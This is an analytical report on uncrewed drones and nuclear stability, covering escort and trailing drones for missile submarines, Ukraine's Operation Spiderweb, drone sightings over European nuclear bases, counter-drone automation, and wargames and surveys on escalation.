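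Finding even one missile submarine matters because so few vessels carry so much of the nuclear force. Britain normally has one on patrol, and the others in port are far easier to attack. An opponent with a 50 percent chance of knowing where the patrolling submarine was would have the same chance of being able to threaten Britain's ability to retaliate. If five were at sea, with the same independent chance for each, the opponent would know where all five were only about 3 percent of the time.

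Submarines have stayed hidden partly because many of the sensors that listen for them cannot move. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that mobile sensors on underwater drones, combined with better data processing, are making submarines easier to detect. A drone can search areas that have no fixed sensors and follow a submarine after finding it.

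### Guards near port and at sea

At the same 2019 event, Tammen said that the Navy was studying how underwater drones could protect its missile submarines. His division was developing the concepts with the Navy's first underwater drone squadron, formed in 2017, according to Shephard's *US Navy eyes using UUVs to protect Columbia submarines*. In 2026 the Navy was still asking industry for new ways to escort the submarines, and for prototypes that could detect, identify and defeat uncrewed systems around bases, in coastal waters and in the open ocean, according to Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026).

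The request followed Ukraine's claim that one of its underwater drones had damaged a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk in 2025. Russia bases no ballistic missile submarines there, but a similar drone could threaten a missile submarine at its pier. Military Times also mentions attackers on a riverbank with anti-tank rockets.

Crewed Coast Guard boats already escort U.S. missile submarines on the surface between their bases, in Georgia and Washington state, and the water where they dive. Anyone on shore can see the submarine there, so an escort reveals nothing new. Replacing some of the boats with drones would mainly create a risk of shooting at a fisherman or a hobbyist's drone.

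An escort is harder to justify after the submarine dives. The Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners, notes that the attack submarine USS North Dakota launched and recovered an underwater drone during a mission in 2015. A missile submarine might release its own guard in the same way, but the drone would make some noise and add another detectable object near a vessel that is trying to stay hidden.

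### Sea Hunter and other followers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the uncrewed ship Sea Hunter to trail submarines, in a programme originally called Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel. Once another sensor had provided a rough position, Sea Hunter would search with sonar, close in and stay with the submarine, perhaps for weeks. DARPA had quiet diesel-electric submarines in mind, but most missile submarines are nuclear-powered and can run fast for much longer, though speed makes them noisier.

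This type of trailing is hard to keep secret. To keep track of a quiet submarine, the ship would probably have to send out sonar pulses, which the submarine's crew would hear. The crew would know they had been found, but not whether the ship was gathering intelligence or guiding an attack.

Sea Hunter has since become a more general experiment. In August 2025 the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* described it and its successor, Seahawk, as prototypes for learning how to use such vessels in the fleet. Its maker, Leidos, said in Seapower (2026) that Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to California on its own in 2026. The voyage is good evidence that it can navigate, but little evidence of whether it could keep following a submarine that was trying to escape.

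Other countries are building vehicles that might do similar work. In 2025 Britain announced Atlantic Bastion, a plan to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic with drones, ships and aircraft. China showed very large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Their size suggests a long range, but observers cannot tell from a parade what sonar they carry or how well they track targets.

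Crewed submarines have long trailed missile submarines. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, list tracking Russian missile submarines among the US Navy's critical undersea missions. A Russian officer who detects an American drone near a missile submarine therefore has good reason to suspect that the drone is following it.

### Telling a guard from a follower

An uncrewed vessel needs quiet engines, good sonar, long endurance and software that keeps a set distance from a submarine, whether it is guarding the submarine or following it. The same vessel can do both jobs. The uncrewed ship Seahawk carried a sonar for tracking submarines when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and in October 2026 it sailed in an aircraft carrier's escort.

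Cameras can sometimes identify a vessel on the surface. Bryan Clark told Stars and Stripes (2026) that cameras on an uncrewed ship could expose Chinese intelligence vessels that look like fishing boats on radar. Underwater, cameras work only at very short range, so navies depend on sound. Sound may reveal a drone's propeller and course, but a drone five miles behind a submarine makes the same noise whether it is listening for pursuers or tracking the submarine itself.

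An uncrewed vehicle's movements over several days might give a better clue to whether it is guarding or following. A guard can keep to a route that its navy planned in advance, while a follower has to react to each turn the submarine makes. But guards will also react to unfamiliar vessels. If a guard chases an opponent's attack submarine away and keeps going, it has become a follower, and the submarine's crew cannot tell when it will stop.

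### Two drones and a hidden submarine

Suppose State A's missile submarine is on patrol in peacetime with an underwater escort drone a few miles ahead. The escort's sonar picks up another small vehicle, which could be a State B drone tracking the submarine, an escort for one of B's own submarines, a weapon or a scientific instrument. The escort must protect its submarine without revealing the submarine's presence.

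| Escort's response | What it gives away | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send a sonar pulse to identify the vehicle | The escort's position | B searches the area for whatever the escort is guarding |
| Follow the vehicle quietly | A's interest in these waters, if B notices | The submarine loses its guard |
| Warn the submarine or the shore | A sound signal, or an antenna above the surface | B records the signal and looks for the receiver |
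| Block, ram or fire | That A has something valuable nearby | A destroys a harmless vehicle or starts a fight |
| Turn away to draw the vehicle off | A clue to where A does not want it to go | B learns the habit and searches in the opposite direction |
| Stay silent and hold course | Little at first | The vehicle finds the submarine, or attacks it |

The sonar pulse is an especially poor choice because B may hear it from much further away than the escort can detect anything with it. The sound must travel to the other vehicle and back for the escort to hear an echo, but it only has to travel one way for B to hear it. Using a small explosive charge as a warning would be worse, since the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 took similar signals for an attack in 1962.

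In peacetime, staying silent is probably the escort's best choice. The submarine has a crew and better sonar, so it has a fair chance of detecting the unknown contact itself and moving away. In wartime the contact is more likely to be a weapon, and an escort that never acts is of little use. Somebody has to change the escort's rules when war begins, but a deeply submerged drone may not receive the message.

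B can learn roughly where a submarine is by finding its escort, even if the escort is silent. If escorts always stay within five nautical miles of their submarine, B has to search a circle of about 80 square nautical miles, but if they may be up to 50 nautical miles away, the circle grows to about 7,900. The wider spacing hides the submarine better but leaves more room for an intruder to pass.

Routine use would help here, as it would with the Rafale's escorts. A navy could often send escorts on the same patrols without a submarine, but this would require a larger fleet of drones and many voyages with nothing to guard.

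Another state could also capture an escort drone. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea as its launch ship was about to recover it, and China returned it five days later. An escort's memory could record where a missile submarine had been, so its designers could make it erase this record if seized. But if the drone had also collided with something, its owner would lose data that might convince the other state the collision was an accident. Governments wrote the main agreements on incidents at sea with crewed ships and aircraft in mind, so these agreements offer little guidance on encounters between two underwater drones.

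### Posen's argument about a conventional war at sea

The encounter described so far takes place in peacetime. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional war could endanger missile submarines even if nobody ordered an attack on them. His example was a war between NATO and the Soviet Union.

The Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines in northern waters near its bases and used ships, aircraft and attack submarines to defend them. NATO needed to protect its Atlantic convoys, and a sensible way to do so was to sink Soviet attack submarines before they reached the open ocean. That meant hunting them in the waters where the missile submarines were hiding. A captain who heard a faint contact could not always tell whether it was an attack submarine or a missile submarine, and waiting to find out might get his crew killed.

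Soviet leaders would then have seen their missile submarines disappear one after another, with no way to know whether the losses were mistakes or the start of an attempt to disarm them. American leaders might not have known either, because submarines at war rarely report home. Each government could have been acting reasonably from its own point of view while the Soviet Union came under growing pressure to use its remaining weapons.

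No such war took place, so nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted. The danger in the 1980s was also partly deliberate, because the US Navy's published strategy of 1986 included attacks on Soviet missile submarines to shift the nuclear balance during a conventional war. Posen's mechanism matters most for governments that want to leave the other side's nuclear forces alone and believe they are doing so.

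Clark and Walton describe defended waters, called bastions, in which US adversaries combine fixed and mobile sensors with aircraft, ships and mines. They want the US Navy to support its submarines with systems that suppress or destroy these defences, so that it could, for instance, sink a Chinese invasion fleet. If the sensors also protect China's missile submarines, destroying the sensors would expose part of China's second-strike force, even if the Americans had a different target.

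Drones could make this kind of escalation more likely, since navies can use them more aggressively than crewed vessels. But a drone can also wait to identify a faint contact more clearly when a captain would fire to save his ship. This helps only if the navy programs the drone to wait, and a navy that is losing a war may prefer to shoot.

### How hard the oceans are to search

Many specialists doubt that drones will expose missile submarines soon, and arithmetic supports them. If a submarine could be anywhere in a million square nautical miles, and each drone could hear it from two miles away, covering the whole area at once would take about 80,000 drones. Only five would be needed to span a strait 20 miles wide, which is why navies look for submarines where the submarines have to pass through narrow water.

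Finding a submarine once is also not enough to sink it later. If the drone loses contact with a submarine moving at 10 knots, six hours later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square nautical miles. Horowitz and colleagues stress that an attacker has to track a target until a weapon can reach it, and a disarming strike would require doing this for every target at roughly the same time. Continuous trailing would solve this problem if it worked, but the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* concedes that states today often fail to detect an adversary's submarines even briefly.

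In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials disagreed about whether AI will expose missile submarines. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, did not think AI was close to making submarines easy to find throughout the oceans, but said that even a 10 percent increase in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, said that nobody could count on hiding such large vessels in the next five to ten years, because AI can pick out increasingly faint signals from noise, though he still wanted to build the Columbia-class missile submarines.

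Vaddi's case is stronger for now because nobody has publicly shown that drones can keep track of a quiet missile submarine in the open ocean. McGuire's worry matters more for a submarine that has to stay hidden for decades. The two also discussed whether states might agree to leave each other's missile submarines alone. Vaddi doubted that the United States would give up the ability to find them, because its war plans include attacks on enemy nuclear forces.

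Submarines are hard to find, which is a strong reply to the fear of a disarming strike but a weaker reply to Posen's argument. An attacker needs only a brief detection to sink one submarine. Hearing a drone for ten minutes could also alarm a submarine's crew, who cannot know how long it has been there.

### Nuclear cruise missiles on other vessels

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. Since then, an opponent that found an American attack submarine in a crisis could have been fairly confident it carried only conventional weapons. The United States now plans to bring back a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile in the 2030s. The Navy intends to put it on Virginia-class attack submarines, and President Trump's proposed new battleships would also carry it.

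Supporters want the missile because Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons. Vaddi noted that several commissions and administrations had found that American regional nuclear forces lagged behind Russia's and, to some extent, China's. Attack submarines could carry such weapons close to a war zone without using an ally's bases.

The drawback is that an opponent could no longer treat attack submarines as purely conventional targets. If ten of fifty American attack submarines carried the missile and an opponent sank five without knowing which were which, there would be about a 69 percent chance that it had destroyed at least one nuclear-armed submarine. This is Posen's problem in reverse, because an ordinary naval campaign would wear down the American nuclear force. The opponent also could not tell whether a cruise missile launched from one of these submarines was nuclear.

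An escort drone would need stricter rules beside a nuclear-armed submarine, but the United States does not normally say which vessels carry nuclear weapons. If the drone behaved differently only when nuclear missiles were aboard, an opponent could watch it to find out which submarines had them. The Navy could avoid this by using the strict rules beside every submarine of the class, but the drones would then give weaker protection to those carrying only conventional weapons.

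### Seahawk and the loss of its control ship

In October 2026 the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt was at sea with Seahawk, an uncrewed vessel 42 metres long and weighing 145 tons. It was the first time a carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that the group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October as the date.

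Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, asked an audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it, and the Navy has not said what equipment it is carrying on this voyage. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, Bradley Martin of RAND, an American research organisation, said the Navy was probably not ready to have Seahawk fire weapons. Clark expected it to work mainly as a distant sensor, and noted that the carrier is faster and could leave it behind.

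The Navy has not settled who should command such vessels. In January a senior officer announced three divisions of uncrewed ships, each with its own commander (Military Times, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026). A Navy photograph from April shows a sailor from one of these divisions steering Seahawk by local remote control (Plummer, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, 2026). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said in February that he was still working out the command structure. In October he called the concepts for deploying uncrewed forces too fragile to make the fleet a true mix of crewed and uncrewed ships (Defense Daily, *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*).

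Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the hardest case in November 2026, in which an enemy sinks the ship that controls the drone. Another ship or a centre on land could take over. The Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic, a Navy engineering organisation, reports that staff in Naples controlled uncrewed systems in Portugal during a test. However, long-distance control needs a working link, and the enemy may jam it while attacking the ship.

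The drone's software would first have to detect the loss of the destroyer controlling it. The drone stops receiving signals whether the destroyer has sunk, is being jammed or has switched off its radios to hide. If the software waits only five minutes before accepting a new controller, it may switch controllers every time the destroyer hides, but a five-hour wait could leave the drone without anyone in command for most of a battle. The crews of two surviving ships might also each believe that the other ship has sunk and send conflicting orders, so the drone needs a fixed order of succession and a way to verify who sent an order.

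The new commander may also lack information that the old one had. Suppose the destroyer's captain had told Seahawk to keep out of an area because a nuclear-armed submarine was there, and few others knew why. If the captain dies, the replacement might send Seahawk through that area with its sonar on. The Navy could store the closed area in the drone before it sails, but anyone who captured the drone could learn where the submarine was. The Navy could more safely store several large closed areas, most of them empty, and require every new controller to respect them without being told why.

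## Drones at nuclear bases and around warhead convoys

Nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them spend most of their time on the ground, and cheap drones can now reach them there. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to destroy about a dozen Russian aircraft at their bases, nearly all of them bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Guards at American and European nuclear bases face the same threat. They may have only minutes to decide whether a small aircraft is a hobby drone or a weapon, and their commanders have to decide how much of that decision to leave to software.

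### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks near the runways. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the number of drones at 117. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases and reports that the attack on one of them, Ukrainka, failed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that every confirmed loss was at Olenya in the far north or Belaya in Siberia.

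Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. Independent estimates are much lower. Liang, relying on foreign officials and analyses of imagery, counted seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane destroyed. Justin Bronk, a military analyst quoted in RUSI's *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025), counted twelve destroyed bombers and thought several others were probably damaged. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported 15 losses confirmed by satellite and up to 23 visible in the drones' footage. Some of the gap arises because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it, but even 23 is little more than half of Ukraine's figure.

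The loss to Russia's nuclear forces was small and did not put the country's ability to retaliate in doubt. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, estimates that Russia had between 60 and 73 long-range bombers of the two types covered by New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that ran until February 2026. These bombers made up 12 or 13 percent of Russia's strategic nuclear missiles and aircraft. Seven lost Tu-95s would be about a tenth of the bombers but little more than 1 percent of the whole force. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing them will take a long time.

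The SBU said the drones combined manual control with artificial intelligence. Its statement, quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, said some drones lost their signal in flight and used AI to continue the mission along a planned route. This is Ukraine's own account, and it does not establish how many aircraft the drones hit without an operator's help. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator, for instance to identify a target. Ukraine's claim is still plausible, because the SBU prepared for a year and a half and large parked aircraft are much easier to recognise than vehicles moving along a front.

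If the SBU's account is accurate, its drones carried on with an attack after losing their control link, when nobody could call them off. That would be the most dangerous response to a lost link for an escort on a nuclear raid.

The bombers probably had no nuclear weapons aboard. Starchak writes that Soviet and Russian bombers have had nothing to do with nuclear missiles since 1963, apart from armed Arctic patrols between 1985 and 1987. In recent years Russia has used them to fire conventional cruise missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine. Warheads may have been in bunkers near the runways, but Russia does not publish where it keeps the warheads for its bombers, so outsiders cannot be sure how far the nearest one was from the explosions. Ukrainian drones can reach weapons stores. In March 2025 they hit a warehouse of conventional cruise missiles at Engels, another bomber base.

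### Russia's nuclear doctrine and its response

Putin had approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, six months before the attack. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's English translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. None obliges Russia to do so, because the president makes the decision.

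One condition for nuclear use in Russia's updated doctrine is an attack on vital state or military sites whose disruption would undermine the response of its nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* notes that the 2020 doctrine already contained this condition. Ukraine attacked part of the nuclear forces, but losing about 1 percent of Russia's missiles and bombers would hardly undermine a response.

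The doctrine also covers cases where Russia has reliable information that a massive wave of aircraft, missiles or drones has taken off and crossed its border. The Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia, so the clause that mentions drones, read literally, did not apply to their attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

Moscow could have found other grounds for nuclear use in its doctrine. The doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or gives support, and the United States, Britain and France all support Ukraine. It also allows nuclear use against conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory. Russia's leaders could have argued that the attack posed such a threat, but few outsiders would have believed them.

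Russia responded with conventional weapons. On 6 June its defence ministry described a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine as retaliation. This choice supports the argument in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* (Starchak, 2024) that Russia's red lines are only really visible on the battlefield.

### Two explanations for Russia's restraint

Some analysts had expected Russia to hold back. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, said in The Moscow Times' *Russia’s New Nuclear Doctrine Takes Advantage of Ambiguity* (2024) that nuclear escalation over events in the Ukraine war did not seem credible. He argued that it would not help Russia win and could bring a direct clash with NATO. Because he said this before the attack, Russia's response supports his argument more strongly than it would support an explanation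 made up afterwards.

Starchak similarly concludes from Spiderweb that Russia's nuclear doctrine is directed at the United States and at preventing a global war, and that attacks like this one will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. Russian planners had left the bombers in the open partly because they assumed that fear of a nuclear response would deter anyone from attacking them.

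Russia may instead have held back because of the circumstances of this war. The bombers had spent years firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Starchak considers them legitimate targets in practice. Ukraine claimed responsibility at once, had an obvious reason to attack and had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles.

If drones damaged two Russian missile submarines at their piers during a crisis with NATO and nobody claimed the attack, Moscow would have to guess who had sent the drones and whether more were coming. Those submarines have no record comparable to the bombers' of striking cities with conventional missiles, and each carries far more of Russia's retaliatory force than a bomber does. Starchak warns that future operations could target submarines in port and missile systems whose positions are known. He leaves open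 where the red line lies and how a state could identify an attacker who stays silent.

Spiderweb is good evidence that a deliberate attack on a nuclear-capable bomber does not automatically lead to nuclear war. It gives little reason to be confident that the same holds for submarines, loaded weapons, accidents or a confrontation between nuclear powers.

Escalation could also take the form of a nuclear buildup. Starchak thinks Russia may make up for its lost bombers by expanding its other nuclear forces without inspection. That would take years, and other governments could easily fail to connect it with the drones.

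### Missile convoys and their guards

The US Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III intercontinental missiles in silos spread across the northern plains. The missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana alone covers about 13,800 square miles. Crews have to drive to the silos to maintain the missiles, and the Air Force moves warheads and missile parts by road under armed escort.

On 8 January 2026 two MH-139A Grey Wolf helicopters escorted an operational missile convoy for the first time. The convoy of maintenance and armoured security vehicles travelled to a silo more than 100 miles east of Malmstrom and back, according to Turner's *MH-139 Grey Wolf helicopters complete first operational ICBM convoy security mission* (2026). The helicopters completed the six-hour trip without needing to refuel. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys MH-139A Helicopters for First Minuteman III Nuclear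 Convoy* (2026) does not mention a warhead in the convoy.

The helicopter's crew can use infrared cameras to look for vehicles approaching the route or people hiding among trees. The helicopter relays radio messages, carries two machine guns and can deliver nine armed people where the convoy needs them. It is about 50 percent faster than the Vietnam-era Huey it replaces. Army Recognition says its autopilot reduces fatigue, which matters when a crew has to stay alert for hours.

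A drone could take over watching and relaying, and a small one could fly ahead to look around a bend, but a drone could not deliver a team to retake a captured truck. Guards inside a fenced base can assume that strangers should not be there, but convoys share public roads with ranchers and delivery drivers. A drone that treated every unknown vehicle near the convoy as hostile would soon threaten an innocent person.

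Missile guards are also learning to shoot at drones. On 14 and 15 May 2026, airmen of the 90th Missile Wing, which operates missiles from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, trained with personnel from other commands at Camp Guernsey. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Conducts Multicommand Counter-UAS Qualification* (2026), they fired small arms with advanced aiming equipment at targets that included balloons tied to a drone. The equipment helps with aiming, but a person decides whether to fire. The department reported that the training had made airmen more confident but gave no hit rates, so it is hard to judge how well they would do against a drone flown to get past them.

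Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Issues Guidance on UAV Threats* reports that in 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, issued classified guidance for guards on small drones that threatened or watched nuclear facilities. He did not want a young marine or airman to have to work out what to do on the spot. He told senators that recent drone flights near nuclear sites had been incidental, but that the Islamic State group was using armed drones in Mosul and he feared similar attacks on weapons stores.

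Hyten's guidance set a human guard's response before anyone saw the drone, roughly as a programmer sets a machine's response in advance. But a guard can still notice that the suspicious drone belongs to a survey crew waving from the road.

### Reported drones over European nuclear bases

For three nights from 31 October 2025, people reported drones near Kleine-Brogel, a Belgian air base that probably holds American nuclear bombs. Defence minister Theo Francken confirmed the flights and said they resembled a spying operation, according to Rostampour (2025) in *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*. Silk (2025) reported in *Belgium* that a jammer failed to stop the drones. Russia denied involvement.

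The evidence later began to look much weaker. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Integraal Verslag* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing in January, records that Belgium's crisis centre logged 558 sightings over sensitive places between 1 September and 21 January. Of these, 66 were over nuclear sites, 130 over military sites, and 362 over airports and plants handling dangerous chemicals. Interior minister Bernard Quintin told the hearing that many reports were false alarms or duplicates, though people may also have missed some flights. Police who went to look confirmed a few sightings but never caught an operator. In the first weeks, technical equipment detected hardly any drones.

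In 2026 an investigation by the broadcaster VRT found no evidence of hostile drones over Belgian bases or airports. The defence ministry replied that Belgian security services considered Russian involvement the most plausible hypothesis, even without formal proof (The Brussels Times, *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan*, 2026). In May, the opposition motion *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een onderzoek door het Rekenhof* (Ponthier and Verbelen, 2026) said that the public had still seen no hard evidence and that the judicial inquiry had no clear results. The opposition had political reasons to attack Francken, but Quintin's admission about false alarms also supports their doubts.

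Suspected drones flew over Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, one evening in December 2025. In TWZ's *Nuclear Submarine Base Drone Incursion Prompts French Military Response*, a French official confirmed an overflight of the surrounding peninsula. French forces used jammers but brought nothing down, and investigators identified no pilots. According to The Defense Post's *Drones*, prosecutors had found no link with foreign interference and were still trying to confirm what the objects were.

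Officials confirmed drone flights at both Kleine-Brogel and Île Longue, but neither the Belgian nor the French government has publicly shown a recovered drone or identified an operator. Some of the drones were probably real. The evidence is too weak to show that anyone was systematically spying on nuclear weapons.

In November, Dutch forces fired from the ground at drones reported over Volkel, an air base that holds American nuclear weapons, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Netherlands opens fire on suspicious drones near air base*. The defence minister said the drones had left and that nobody had found them. A member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament later asked whether guards had seen the drones only with the naked eye and not on radar.

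### Detecting, jamming and shooting

Cantwell writes in *Defeating the Drones* that defenders probably have minutes to respond to a small drone if they detect it early, but may have only seconds if they detect it late. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers two kilometres in two minutes and the last 300 metres in 18 seconds. A base could use software to find drones, jam them or shoot them down, and the harm from a mistake grows with each step.

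| What the software does | If the object is harmless | If the software misses an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detects and warns | Guards respond for nothing and may take the next alarm less seriously | People and aircraft stay in the open |
| Jams | Friendly radios or nearby aircraft lose signals, and a stray drone may land or crash in the wrong place | The drone keeps its link to the operator |
| Fires | Bullets or wreckage may hit people, or the target may turn out to have a crew | The drone can reach an aircraft or a weapons store |

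Automated detection offers the most benefit for the least danger. In January 2024, radar at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, picked up incoming drones, but a friendly drone returning at the same time had distracted the soldiers on duty, and they did not recognise the threat. The attack killed three soldiers. Cantwell thinks recognising the threat even a couple of minutes earlier might have given people time to take cover. Software that tracked the friendly drone and warned about the others could have helped without firing at anything.

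Belgium had about four reported drone sightings a day, few of which anyone could confirm. Combining several kinds of sensor should reduce false alarms, because each kind has different weaknesses. Radio receivers can locate a drone and sometimes its operator, but they miss drones that transmit nothing. Microphones can pick up the motors of those drones, but only at short range, and cameras need clear weather and a direct view.

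The harm from a false detection depends on who receives it. If software mistakes a flock of birds for a drone swarm and alerts only the guardroom, a few guards are woken unnecessarily. If the same report goes into a national warning system during a crisis, leaders may believe that a large attack on their nuclear forces has begun. Russia's doctrine makes reliable information about a massive drone attack across the border a possible reason for nuclear use, so a person should compare a base's report with other evidence before passing it to national leaders. The software should still be able to alert the base's own guards without confirmation.

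Successful jamming cuts a drone's control link without destroying the drone, which then does whatever it was programmed to do when the link is lost. A hobbyist's drone may fly home or land on the spot, which could be inside the base. An attacker's drone may carry on, as the SBU says some of its drones did. Cantwell notes that radio jammers do not work against preprogrammed drones or those controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Automated jamming would therefore work better against careless amateurs than against the attackers whom guards fear most.

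Jamming can also disrupt friendly systems. Quintin told the Belgian hearing that jamming at an airport was possible only after air traffic had stopped. Around a missile convoy, it might cut off the radio messages that the helicopter was relaying to the guards. The convoy commander would know whether those messages mattered at that moment, which is a good reason to leave the decision to jam to the commander.

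The main argument for automatic fire is speed. A person who sees a drone 300 metres away has 18 seconds to identify it, get permission to fire and hit it, and in a mass attack several may arrive at once. But bullets that miss land elsewhere, and Quintin ruled out using firearms against drones in built-up areas, such as those around an airport or power station. Misidentification could be even worse, because an automatic gun could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone and kill the crew. A Belgian opposition politician said that a newspaper had published footage of a supposedly large and dangerous drone that was actually a police helicopter.

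The safety limits on American warheads make it very unlikely that a hit from a small drone would cause a nuclear explosion. A hit could still kill people and scatter plutonium, as the accident at Palomares did. That risk justifies a strong defence, but not a gun that fires at every unknown object near a weapons store. A commander could instead switch a gun to automatic once an attack had clearly begun and friendly aircraft had left a marked area. This would give people time to deal with the isolated sightings that make up most peacetime reports, and let the gun react quickly to a swarm.

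Roofs, nets and concrete shelters protect aircraft with no need to identify the attacker, and they work equally well whether a person or software steers the drone. Cantwell calls them cheap compared with weapons. Russia was slow to build them. Its defence minister publicly promised bomber shelters in July 2024, and shortly before Spiderweb he viewed a model of a half-open fabric hangar that, according to Starchak, would not have stopped the drones. Solid shelters would protect the bombers better but would also hide them from satellites. New START allowed shelters only if they did not hinder monitoring of the number of aircraft. Without such a rule, shelters can also conceal whether a bomber's crew is loading nuclear weapons.

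## Experiments on machines, people and escalation

No drone is known to have started a fight while escorting a nuclear-armed aircraft, so researchers study the danger indirectly. They have run wargames, questioned British citizens and politicians about nuclear threats, had language models play presidents, and measured how often people accept a machine's mistakes. None of these experiments put software in charge of an escort, so they provide more evidence about the people who would supervise an escort drone, or see it approaching on radar, than about the drone itself.

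### Shooting at vehicles without crews

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies rely heavily on autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, during which they set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The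 Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. When the game stopped, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

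China may have thought its attacks carried little risk because the ship and the aircraft had no one aboard, but its opponents found the attacks unacceptable and retaliated against a target with people inside. An opponent might likewise shoot down a bomber's escort drone as a mild warning, and the bomber's crew would then have seconds to decide whether they would be attacked next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Japanese account better supports confusion as the cause, because the one-ship blockade would have puzzled the Americans just as much if a human admiral had spent a week planning it.

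RAND's researchers also considered how the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is physically at risk. They judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines fight, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. An autonomous escort is closer to the second case. It has no crew, but it flies beside a crewed aircraft carrying a warhead, so its decisions expose other people.

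This was one exploratory game in which the conflict stayed conventional, and other players might have behaved differently. Japan and the United States, which left more decisions to people, lost the initiative to China, so a navy could read the same result as an argument for more automation.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution about collisions between American and Chinese drones. In their report, they urged the United States to take the lead in writing rules to prevent such collisions, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The experts who played evidently took the danger seriously, but such a game cannot measure how likely a collision is to escalate.

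### Threats that a machine would carry out

A nuclear threat may be more believable if a machine would carry it out, because a president who has to order the strike may lose his nerve, and his opponent knows this. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea by presenting 800 British citizens with a crisis involving a Russian nuclear threat in September 2023. About half read about an automated threat and the rest about one without automation. It also surveyed members of the British parliament. Automated threats seemed more credible, apparently because they left less to human control.

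Britain was a fairly hard test because it has its own nuclear weapons and could retaliate. The researchers questioned ordinary citizens, who do not make nuclear decisions, because earlier experiments had found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it.

But the respondents were answering a questionnaire, with no real cities at risk. They could also assume that the automated system was on. A real British government would have to work out whether Russia had switched it on, and Russia would have a strong incentive to claim that it had.

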